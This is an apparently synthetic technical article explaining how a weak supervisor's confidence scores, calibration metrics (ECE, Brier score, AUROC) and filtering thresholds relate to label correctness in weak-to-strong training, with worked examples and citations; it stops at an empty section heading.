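# Weak supervisor confidence and calibration as a signal of label correctness

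## Weak supervisors, confidence scores and two tests of a score

Supervised machine learning needs labelled examples, and careful human labels are expensive or, for some tasks, unobtainable. One substitute is to train a model, called the student, on labels predicted by a smaller or less capable model, called the weak supervisor. Some of these weak labels are wrong. Most classifiers attach a probability to each label they produce, and this probability, the supervisor's confidence, can be a clue to which labels are wrong. Its usefulness depends on calibration and ranking quality, which are easily confused, though a score can have either one without the other. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average, and good ranking quality means that right labels tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

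### From a small model's labels to a stronger model

Much of the current interest goes back to an experiment at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model supervising a larger one as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. For language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the small model on the true labels of the first half, and had it label the second half. They then trained a larger model on those weak labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to get a ceiling for its performance.

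In the language tasks, the student received soft labels, meaning the supervisor's whole probability distribution over the classes. In the chess puzzles, it received hard labels, which gave only the move the supervisor rated most likely.

To measure success they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}$$

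A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on true labels. In one of their image experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on the features of a newer network reached 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on true ones. Weak supervision closed 4.1 points of the 7.1-point gap, a PGR of about 58%.

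The student ended up more accurate than its teacher, so it did not copy all of the teacher's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out the consequence for simple linear students, where two groups of supervisors can have the same average squared error, 5, and still leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The value of a training set therefore depends on more than its share of correct labels, though that share is still the obvious thing to improve. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) treats weak-to-strong training as a data selection problem, in which one scores every weak label and trains the student only on the labels with the highest scores, so the result depends on how good the score is.

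### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive, neutral and negative, and its logits for one review are 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is "positive" with confidence 0.84. Doubling every logit leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. The choice of label does not determine the scale of the logits, which is one reason to doubt that a confidence of 0.84 means an 84% chance that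 the label is correct.

Language models can work as classifiers in the same way. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) take the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D where the answer should come, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the largest as the confidence.

Confidence is harder to score for free-form answers. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. One of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' baselines corrects for length by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities, which for the ten-token answer corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, each with its own share of the probability.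 Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, therefore generate several likely answers, group those that mean the same and add up their probabilities. A cruder version, which Terranova and colleagues use on multiple-choice questions, is to sample ten answers and count how many agree with the most common one.

Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating, such as "73%", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. It requires no access to the model's internals, but because it is generated text, it may not match the model's underlying probabilities. Finally, a probe is a small classifier trained on the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. Unlike the other scores, a probe needs some true labels to learn from.

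### Does the number mean what it appears to mean?

The usual formal definition of calibration is the one in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label, $y$ for the true one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

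Of 100 labels with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right.

With a finite dataset hardly any two labels have exactly the same confidence, so Guo and colleagues group them into $M$ bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. The diagram has a blind spot, in that it does not show how many labels each bin holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes care of that by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the $n$ labels:

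$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of label $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - r_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A confidence of 0.5 on everything gives 0.25, whatever the accuracy.

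### Does the number sort right from wrong?

Ranking quality ignores the values and looks only at the order. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve itself plots the share of right labels above a cut-off against the share of wrong labels above it, for every possible cut-off, but the area has a plainer reading. Draw one right label and one wrong label at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

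$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well softmax confidence separates correct answers from errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their network got 20.7% of the test images wrong, with an average confidence of 66% on those errors, yet the AUROC was 0.87. They took the 66% as a sign that softmax confidence is misleading when read as a probability. That reading needs some care, because a perfectly calibrated model also has positive confidence on its errors. If it gives 100 labels a confidence of 0.8, 20 of them are wrong. The AUROC is the more reliable finding, and it shows that errors can have high confidence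 and still score below most of the correct answers.

A filter turns the order into a decision, and two numbers describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of all labels that the filter keeps, and purity is the share of right labels among those. With a cut-off $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau \text{ and } r_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

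Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the same two quantities for models that may decline to answer. They also use the best purity that any ordering could reach. If a share $a$ of the labels is right, a perfect ordering ranks all the right labels first, so purity is 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a$ divided by the coverage beyond that. At 70% accuracy, all of the top half could be right, but at most 87.5% of the top 80% could be.

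Real filters perform somewhere between random selection and a perfect ordering. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a confidence filter on the labels of BiomedCLIP, a model for medical images, kept about 51% of the images and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Keeping a random half would have left accuracy at 72.8% on average, and a perfect ordering would have raised it to 100%, so the filter achieved about two fifths of the possible gain.

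Two rankings with the same AUROC can differ in purity. For example, if 700 of 1,000 labels are right, and 30 wrong ones sit at the very top of the ranking and the other 270 at the very bottom, AUROC is 0.9 and the top half is 94% pure. If all 300 wrong labels instead sit just above the 70 lowest right ones, AUROC is still 0.9, but the top half is 100% pure. Errors at the top are the ones that matter for a filter, whereas AUROC averages over the whole list. Purity also depends on how many labels were right to begin with. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84 for their probe on two sets of mathematics problems, with purities of 0.69 and 0.95.

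### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose supervisors A and B each label 1,000 items in a two-class task, and each gets 700 right. A gives every label a confidence of 0.70. B gives its correct labels a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.95.

For A, every label has a confidence of 0.7, and 70% of the labels are right, so ECE is 0. But every comparison between a right and a wrong label is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Selecting the top half by confidence therefore gives a random half, in which 70% of the labels are right on average.

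For B, the 700 labels at 0.99 are all right, a gap of 0.01, and the 300 at 0.95 are all wrong, a gap of 0.95. Treating each confidence value as its own bin, the exact ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.292. (Ten equal bins would put both values together and give 0.278.) This calibration is very poor, but in all 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong label, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is therefore 1, and the top half is 100% pure.

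| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Exact ECE | 0 | 0.292 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Purity of the top half | 70% | 100% |
| Coverage at a cut-off of 0.9 | 0% | 100% |
| Purity at a cut-off of 0.9 | nothing kept | 70% |

B is the far worse calibrated of the two and also the perfect filter. The Brier score, which many papers report as an overall verdict, prefers A. To see why, it helps to split the score into parts, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, do with a decomposition from weather forecasting:

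$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration, based on the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is a credit for sorting, based on how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both supervisors. A's reliability and resolution are both 0. B has the largest possible resolution, 0.21, but also a reliability penalty of 0.271.

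A and B are exaggerated examples, but the same pattern appears in measurements of real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with agreement among sampled answers, using small Qwen2.5 language models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, verbalized confidence never rose above 0.50 after recalibration. It stayed near the overall accuracy, much as A's confidence does.

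Training can also lower a model's ECE without improving its AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for a language model during reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence. A falling ECE is therefore weak evidence that a score has become a better filter.

### Which use needs which property

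Keeping a fixed fraction of the labels, such as the most confident half, requires only a ranking. Any transformation that strictly preserves the order leaves the kept set unchanged, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, so calibration cannot help or hurt.

A fixed cut-off needs both calibration and ranking. If a score is calibrated, keeping every label scored 0.9 or above gives at least 90% purity on average. B's scores are not calibrated, and the same rule keeps all 1,000 of its labels at 70% purity. A cut-off of 0.97 would have separated B's correct labels from its wrong ones perfectly, but finding that cut-off takes some true labels. A's scores are calibrated but don't rank its labels, and they all fall below 0.9, so the rule correctly keeps nothing and the student has no data to train on.

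With soft labels, the student trains directly towards the supervisor's confidence values. On each of B's 300 errors, the student's target puts 0.95 on the wrong class and 0.05 on the right one. On A's errors, the target puts only 0.70 on the wrong class, but on A's correct labels it also puts only 0.70 on the right class.

Confidence weights, which make labels with higher confidence count for more in training, also depend on the values of the scores. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a natural measure of what such weights achieve, the share of total confidence that falls on right labels. For A it is 70%, the same as with no weights. For B it is 693/978, or 70.9%. B's perfect ordering raises the share by less than one percentage point because 0.99 and 0.95 are nearly the same weight.

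B's defect is easier to repair than A's. With a modest sample of true labels, one can map B's 0.99 to 1 and its 0.95 to 0, which makes B perfectly calibrated as well as perfectly ordered. No such map exists for A, because any function of a constant is also constant. However, A's average score of 0.70 equals the true accuracy of the whole label set, while B's average of 0.978 overstates it. Someone who trusted B's average might keep the top 90% of its labels and expect almost no errors, but 200 of those 900 labels would be wrong.

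## Mathematical results on when confidence matches accuracy

The example assumed that supervisor A was calibrated. A real supervisor's probabilities come from training, and the training data don't record how accurate the model is when it outputs 0.8. If its confidence still matches its accuracy, the most likely cause is the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

### Why cross-entropy favours calibration

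Most classifiers and language models train on cross-entropy, which for a single item is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Suppose a two-class model has 70% confidence on a batch of items and gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss on the batch is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

With a confidence of 60% on the same items, the loss would be 0.673, the lowest possible for any single value. To achieve this, the model only has to output 0.6 wherever it used to output 0.7. The labels stay the same, and the model doesn't need to learn anything new about any individual item.

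This works because cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that if an event has probability $p$, a forecast of $p$ gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is also proper, but absolute error is not. On items with 60% accuracy, a confidence of $v$ has an expected absolute error of $0.6(1-v) + 0.4v = 0.6 - 0.2v$, which is lowest at $v = 1$. A model trained on absolute error would therefore do best to output certainty for every label that is more likely right than wrong.

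Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) generalize the 70/60 example to an equivalence in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A loss is strictly proper if forecasting the true probability is the only way to minimize its expected value. Under such a loss, a two-class predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, a share $v$ of the items with score $v$ are positive, so $v$ is already the best forecast for them. If it is not calibrated, replacing each score with the true frequency of positives at that score lowers the loss. The same argument applies when the score is confidence in a label and the event is that the label is correct.

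The condition is local, so a calibrated model can still predict poorly. Supervisor A, for example, always reports a confidence of 0.70, and it meets the condition because no other constant would lower its loss.

### From the equivalence to trained networks

A neural network can't represent every function of its own output, least of all functions with sudden jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a second version that allows only gentle corrections, of the form $v \mapsto v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ never changes faster than $v$ itself. The post-processing gap is the largest drop in squared error that such a correction can achieve. On the other side of the equivalence they put the smooth calibration error (smCE), the largest possible average of $(y - v)\,\eta(v)$, where $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0) and $\eta$ is again gentle and stays between −1 and 1. For every predictor and every data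 distribution,

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

If no gentle correction reduces squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error (smCE) is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the correction is applied to the logits.

These results use smooth calibration error (smCE) because expected calibration error (ECE) can jump when scores change only slightly. If a negative item and a positive item both score 0.5, ECE is 0. If the scores change to 0.49 for the negative item and 0.51 for the positive one, ECE rises to 0.49, because each score now applies to a single item whose label is either 0 or 1. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives this example. According to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), such jumps occur on a finite set of items only where a predictor gives several items the same score.

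Minimising a proper loss can still leave a model miscalibrated, because the model family may not be able to express the needed correction. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression on a single feature $x$. Negative items are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and positive items from −1 to 3, so the two classes are equally common between −1 and 1. The best logistic curve has to rise smoothly through this region. At $x = 0.9$ its confidence in the positive label is about 0.79, although only half of such labels are right. At $x = 1.1$ its confidence is about 0.83, although all of them are right. A correction to the logits would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot express it.

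Deep networks can express such corrections with a few extra layers, but less has been proved about whether ordinary training finds them. Błasiok and colleagues prove that training produces a calibrated network if it finds the global minimum of squared error plus a complexity penalty, provided that corrections are available and add little complexity. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, behaves roughly this way.

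### Language models and free-form answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same idea to a base model, which is a language model after pretraining and before instruction or preference training. Collect all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold. Call the model's total probability for this set $\hat{P}$ and the set's true share of the training distribution $P$. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the set by a factor $s$ and rescale everything to sum to 1. Up to a constant, the cross-entropy becomes

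$$-P \ln s + \ln\bigl(s\hat{P} + 1 - \hat{P}\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{P} - P$. Unless the two are equal, a small rescaling lowers the loss. The algebra is certain, but a small gap in practice still depends on a model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and on training that reaches a local minimum.

The result is also weak, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because it concerns calibration at a single threshold, whereas ECE covers all of them. A model that gives every possible text the same probability meets this condition. And $\hat{P}$ measures how often the model would produce a certain kind of text, which is not the same as the chance that a particular label is right.

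*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's confidence as the total probability of its most probable group of answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The paper proves that this confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if the model's cross-entropy cannot be lowered by reweighting that group based only on its probability. One such reweighting would lower the combined probability of the "Paris" answers from 70% to 60%.

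This adjustment is harder for a language model than it looks. The model produces one token at a time, so to shift probability away from "Paris" answers it has to change the probabilities of the first token. That requires computing, from the question, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had those intermediate probabilities. It is a conjecture that pretraining learns every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this one is easy whenever the model can predict its own answer distribution from the question.

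If the conjecture is right, base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models that reason step by step before answering need not be, because the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning exists. The paper's experiments largely supported these predictions. Researchers can check the condition without true labels by training a small add-on to predict the model's own answers.

### Where the argument breaks down

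The equivalences concern expected loss on new items, but training minimises loss on items the model has seen. A network that memorises a small dataset can bring its training loss so close to zero that no correction could reduce it much further, and still be overconfident on new items. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why the image classifiers Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were badly calibrated, while models trained on massive datasets often are not. A weak supervisor fine-tuned for several passes over a few thousand labels looks more like the older classifiers.

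Calibration also depends on both the model and the data distribution. Burns and colleagues' supervisors were trained on one half of a dataset and labelled the other half, which is the favourable case. Even for base models, Nakkiran and colleagues must assume local optimality on each test dataset separately, because optimality over the whole pretraining mixture does not guarantee it for any one part. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), on monitoring safety classifiers, similarly warns that scores recalibrated on one period's traffic may lose their calibration when the traffic changes.

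Finally, the loss has to remain proper. Preference training pushes a language model towards outputs that people or reward models prefer, and reinforcement learning on right answers rewards only correctness. Suppose one of two answers is right with probability 0.6, and the model gives it with probability $v$. The expected reward is $0.6v + 0.4(1-v)$, which is highest at $v = 1$, so training pushes the model towards certainty, as absolute error does. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training, does not use a proper loss either. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training but doesn't rule it out.

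### Thresholds and the purity they yield

Suppose, then, that the probabilities are good. How should one use them to reject labels? Chow's rule, from 1970, covers the ideal case. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejected item cost $d$. If the true probability of the most likely class is $p_{\max}$, keeping its label has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$, so one should keep it when

$$p_{\max} \ge 1 - d$$

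The total loss is the sum of the losses on each item, so no other rule has a lower expected total. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring exams by the same logic. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

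The same ordering is best when the number of labels to keep is fixed. The expected number of correct labels among those kept is the sum of their $p_{\max}$ values, and keeping the items with the largest values maximises that sum.

Chow's rule needs true class probabilities, and a calibrated score can be far from those. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes confusing the two as a common mistake. Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that someone who decides whether to take an umbrella using only a calibrated rain forecast can use the same threshold as if the forecast were the true probability. Thresholding a calibrated confidence is therefore the best rule among those that use only that confidence. Because A's confidence is always 0.70, the only such rules for A are to keep everything, keep nothing, or choose at random.

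Calibration has a second and more practical consequence. Let $r$ be 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and keep all labels with confidence $c \ge \tau$. If the confidence is calibrated on the pool, then $E[r \mid c] = c$, and averaging over the kept labels gives

$$\text{expected purity} = E[r \mid c \ge \tau] = E[c \mid c \ge \tau]$$

The expected purity is the mean confidence of the labels kept. If a filter keeps 100 labels at 0.99 confidence, 200 at 0.90 and 100 at 0.80, the expected number of correct labels is 359 out of 400, or about 90%. The same calculation gives the expected purity at every coverage without checking any labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* states the identity separately for each predicted class, which requires the scores to be calibrated within each class.

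How badly does the estimate fail when calibration is only approximate? Gopalan and Hu show that ECE equals the largest average of $b(c)(r - c)$ over all functions $b$ with values between −1 and 1. A filter is one such function, equal to 1 for kept labels and 0 for the rest. It follows that

$$\bigl|\,\text{purity} - \text{mean confidence of kept labels}\,\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{coverage}}$$

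An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 guarantees that the estimated accuracy of the kept labels is within 6 percentage points when a filter keeps half the pool, but only within 30 when it keeps a tenth. A small ECE over the whole pool is therefore a weak guarantee for a strict filter, because the few labels it keeps may account for most of the error.

If some true labels are available, one can estimate accuracy without assuming that the model is calibrated. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) starts from the mean softmax confidence on unlabelled data and corrects it with a labelled sample. If the labelled sample has a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.84, one subtracts 0.07 from the unlabelled mean. The resulting estimate is unbiased no matter how miscalibrated the model is, as long as the labelled sample is representative.

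### The Brier score of supervisors A and B

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition of the Brier score in 1973. Let a share $w_k$ of the labels have confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

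A's total is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the total for B, the better filter, is 0.271 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.271.

Reliability also equals the reduction in squared error that the best possible remapping of the scores would achieve. Remapping can't improve A's Brier score, but it could reduce B's from 0.271 to a perfect 0. Even the gentle corrections in Błasiok and colleagues' theorem are enough to make B score better than A. They can't map 0.99 and 0.95 to 1 and 0, because that would require a jump, but they can lower them to about 0.72 and 0.64. B's Brier score then falls to 0.178, below A's 0.210. This reduction of 0.093 is within the theorem's limits, which are 0.077 and 0.557 for B's smCE of 0.278.

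When choosing a filter, it makes sense to subtract reliability before comparing A and B. This leaves 0.21 for A and 0 for B, which ranks them in the same order as the purity of their top halves.

### Groups of items that are systematically wrong

Murphy's terms compare items with different scores, so they do not measure differences among items with the same score. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a separate measure, grouping loss, for how much the true probabilities vary among items with the same confidence score. The calibration error can be zero even when these probabilities vary, because those above the score can cancel out those below it.

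Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 film reviews, each with a confidence of 0.9. It labels the 900 plainly written reviews correctly and the 100 sarcastic ones incorrectly. Its accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated at this score. But because every label has the same confidence, no cut-off can remove the 100 wrong labels without also removing the 900 correct ones. If the errors fell at random, accuracy would be the same, but a student trained on the labels might average them out. Because the errors all fall on sarcastic reviews, the labels consistently train the student to misread sarcasm.

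The group also makes the confidence unreliable when the data change. If the pool has twice the share of sarcastic reviews, the confidence is still 0.9 but the purity is 80%.

Gopalan and Hu give a medical example, in which a risk score is calibrated for the general population but wrong for a small set of patients with a particular history. They discuss multicalibration as a remedy, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Predicted classes are the obvious groups to start with. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that accuracy estimates from average confidence generalise poorly to imbalanced datasets, which are common in medical imaging, and fits separate correction parameters for each class. Sarcasm is harder to handle because it is not one of the classes. A random sample of 200 reviews with true labels would contain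 about 20 sarcastic ones, which is enough to expose the problem, but only if someone checks them separately.

### Does the student inherit the supervisor's calibration?

A student that closely imitates its supervisor's soft labels should end up about as well calibrated as the supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put this into a formula. Let $d$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 when they agree exactly. For a two-class task their bounds amount to

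$$\bigl|\,\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{supervisor}}\,\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

The bounds are loose, since a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.10. They are also false as stated. Suppose the supervisor scores the two items from the earlier example 0.5 and 0.5, and the student scores them 0.49 and 0.51. The divergence is about 0.0002, so the formula allows a difference of 0.014, but the actual difference is 0.49. The proof mistakenly treats the chance of a class given the score as if it were the chance given the item. The two are equal when every item has its own score, but not in general. The proof does establish a limit on how much the two models can differ in their average distance from the true class probabilities.

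The idea survives if smCE replaces ECE. Moving a prediction by some amount changes the average inside smCE by at most twice that amount, so for a two-class task

$$\bigl|\,\text{smCE}_{\text{student}} - \text{smCE}_{\text{supervisor}}\,\bigr| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

Yao and colleagues' experiments fit this weaker claim. Small GPT-2 and Pythia language models judged which of two replies people had preferred as less harmful, with 4,000 examples each for training the supervisor, weak labelling and testing. In one set of runs, the smallest models were the supervisors and were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.042 and 0.049. As the larger students trained for more passes over the weak labels, their ECE fell towards the supervisor's, but their accuracy fell too. The largest GPT-2 student ended below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model.

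## Estimating calibration error from a finite sample

Yao and colleagues' ECEs of 0.042 and 0.049 are estimates from a finite test set, like nearly all published calibration errors. Chance errors push the usual estimate up, and averaging within bins pushes it down.

### The binned estimate, step by step

Suppose someone checks 100 of a weak supervisor's labels against the truth. The usual procedure sorts them by confidence into ten bins of equal width. Here only three of the bins contain any labels:

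| Confidence | Labels | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.66 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the labels gives an ECE of 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.067. A perfectly calibrated supervisor with the same confidences would, on average, have an ECE of about 0.043 on 100 labels, so this result doesn't show that the supervisor's confidence is off by about 7 percentage points.

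The cause is the absolute value in the formula, which counts chance errors in either direction as miscalibration. If a bin holds $n$ labels, and both the confidence and the true accuracy are $a$, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the measured confidence in a bin will differ from the measured accuracy by chance. At 80% accuracy, the average absolute gap is about 0.07 with 20 labels in the bin and about 0.02 with 200. This upward bias is largest for well-calibrated models. When confidence is far from accuracy, the gap keeps the same sign from sample to sample, so most of the chance errors cancel on average.

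The bias also grows with the number of bins. With 500 labels spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated supervisor at 80% accuracy has an expected ECE of about 0.03 for 5 bins, 0.06 for 20 and 0.10 for 50.

The expected gap also depends on the supervisor's accuracy. With 20 labels per bin, it is about 0.04 for a perfectly calibrated supervisor at 95% accuracy and 0.09 for one at 60%, so the less accurate supervisor looks worse calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated. For this reason, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that comparing two models by their raw ECEs alone is unjustified.

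### Errors hidden inside a bin

For supervisor B, the binned ECE is instead too low, at 0.278 compared with the exact 0.292. Both of B's scores fall in the top bin, where its slight underconfidence on correct labels cancels part of its overconfidence on wrong ones.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error and can be much smaller. For any fixed set of bins, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. The gap is smaller in practice but still large enough to matter. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

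Using more bins makes the estimate miss less of the calibration error, but also makes it noisier. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, find that the best number of bins grows with the sample size and also depends on the model, so no single number suits every study.

Bin placement is an easier choice. Equal-width bins split the confidence scale evenly, whereas equal-mass bins each hold the same number of labels. Neural networks tend to give most labels very high confidence, so most labels fall in the top equal-width bin and the lower bins hold too few for a stable accuracy estimate. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, equal-mass bins consistently gave the smaller bias. Scores that take only a few values, such as a language model's verbalized confidence in multiples of 10%, are an exception. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024)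 discuss Finnish rain forecasts of this kind and consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin.

### Classes and tasks that cancel out

ECE as defined so far is top-label, meaning that it checks only the confidence in the predicted class. A classwise version checks the probability of every class separately and averages the results. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example in which the two disagree. A three-class model makes only two predictions, equally often:

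| Class | First case, predicted | First case, true | Second case, predicted | Second case, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The model's confidence is always 0.6, but its labels are right 70% of the time when it predicts one class and 50% when it predicts another. That averages to 60%, so the top-label ECE is 0, while the average classwise error is 0.13. Filtering hard labels at a cut-off of 0.6 would therefore keep labels that are more accurate in one class than in the other. A student trained on soft labels would also learn the wrong probabilities for the classes that the supervisor did not choose.

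The same cancellation occurs when a study pools tasks. If a supervisor has a confidence of 0.8 on every item, and is 95% accurate on an easy task and 65% accurate on a hard one, its ECE is 0.15 on each task but 0 when equal numbers of items from both are pooled. Real models' confidence can also vary little with difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was then 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, so it can't have been calibrated on both.

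Pooling can also inflate AUROC. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.9 on every easy item and 0.6 on every hard one, with the same accuracies as before, all scores within each task are tied and AUROC is 0.5. Over the pooled items, AUROC is 0.73 because the score separates easy items from hard ones. A filter using this score would improve purity only by removing the hard task from the training set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes several measures that group similar items before computing the gaps, but reporting each task separately is enough when the tasks are known.

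### Removing the noise

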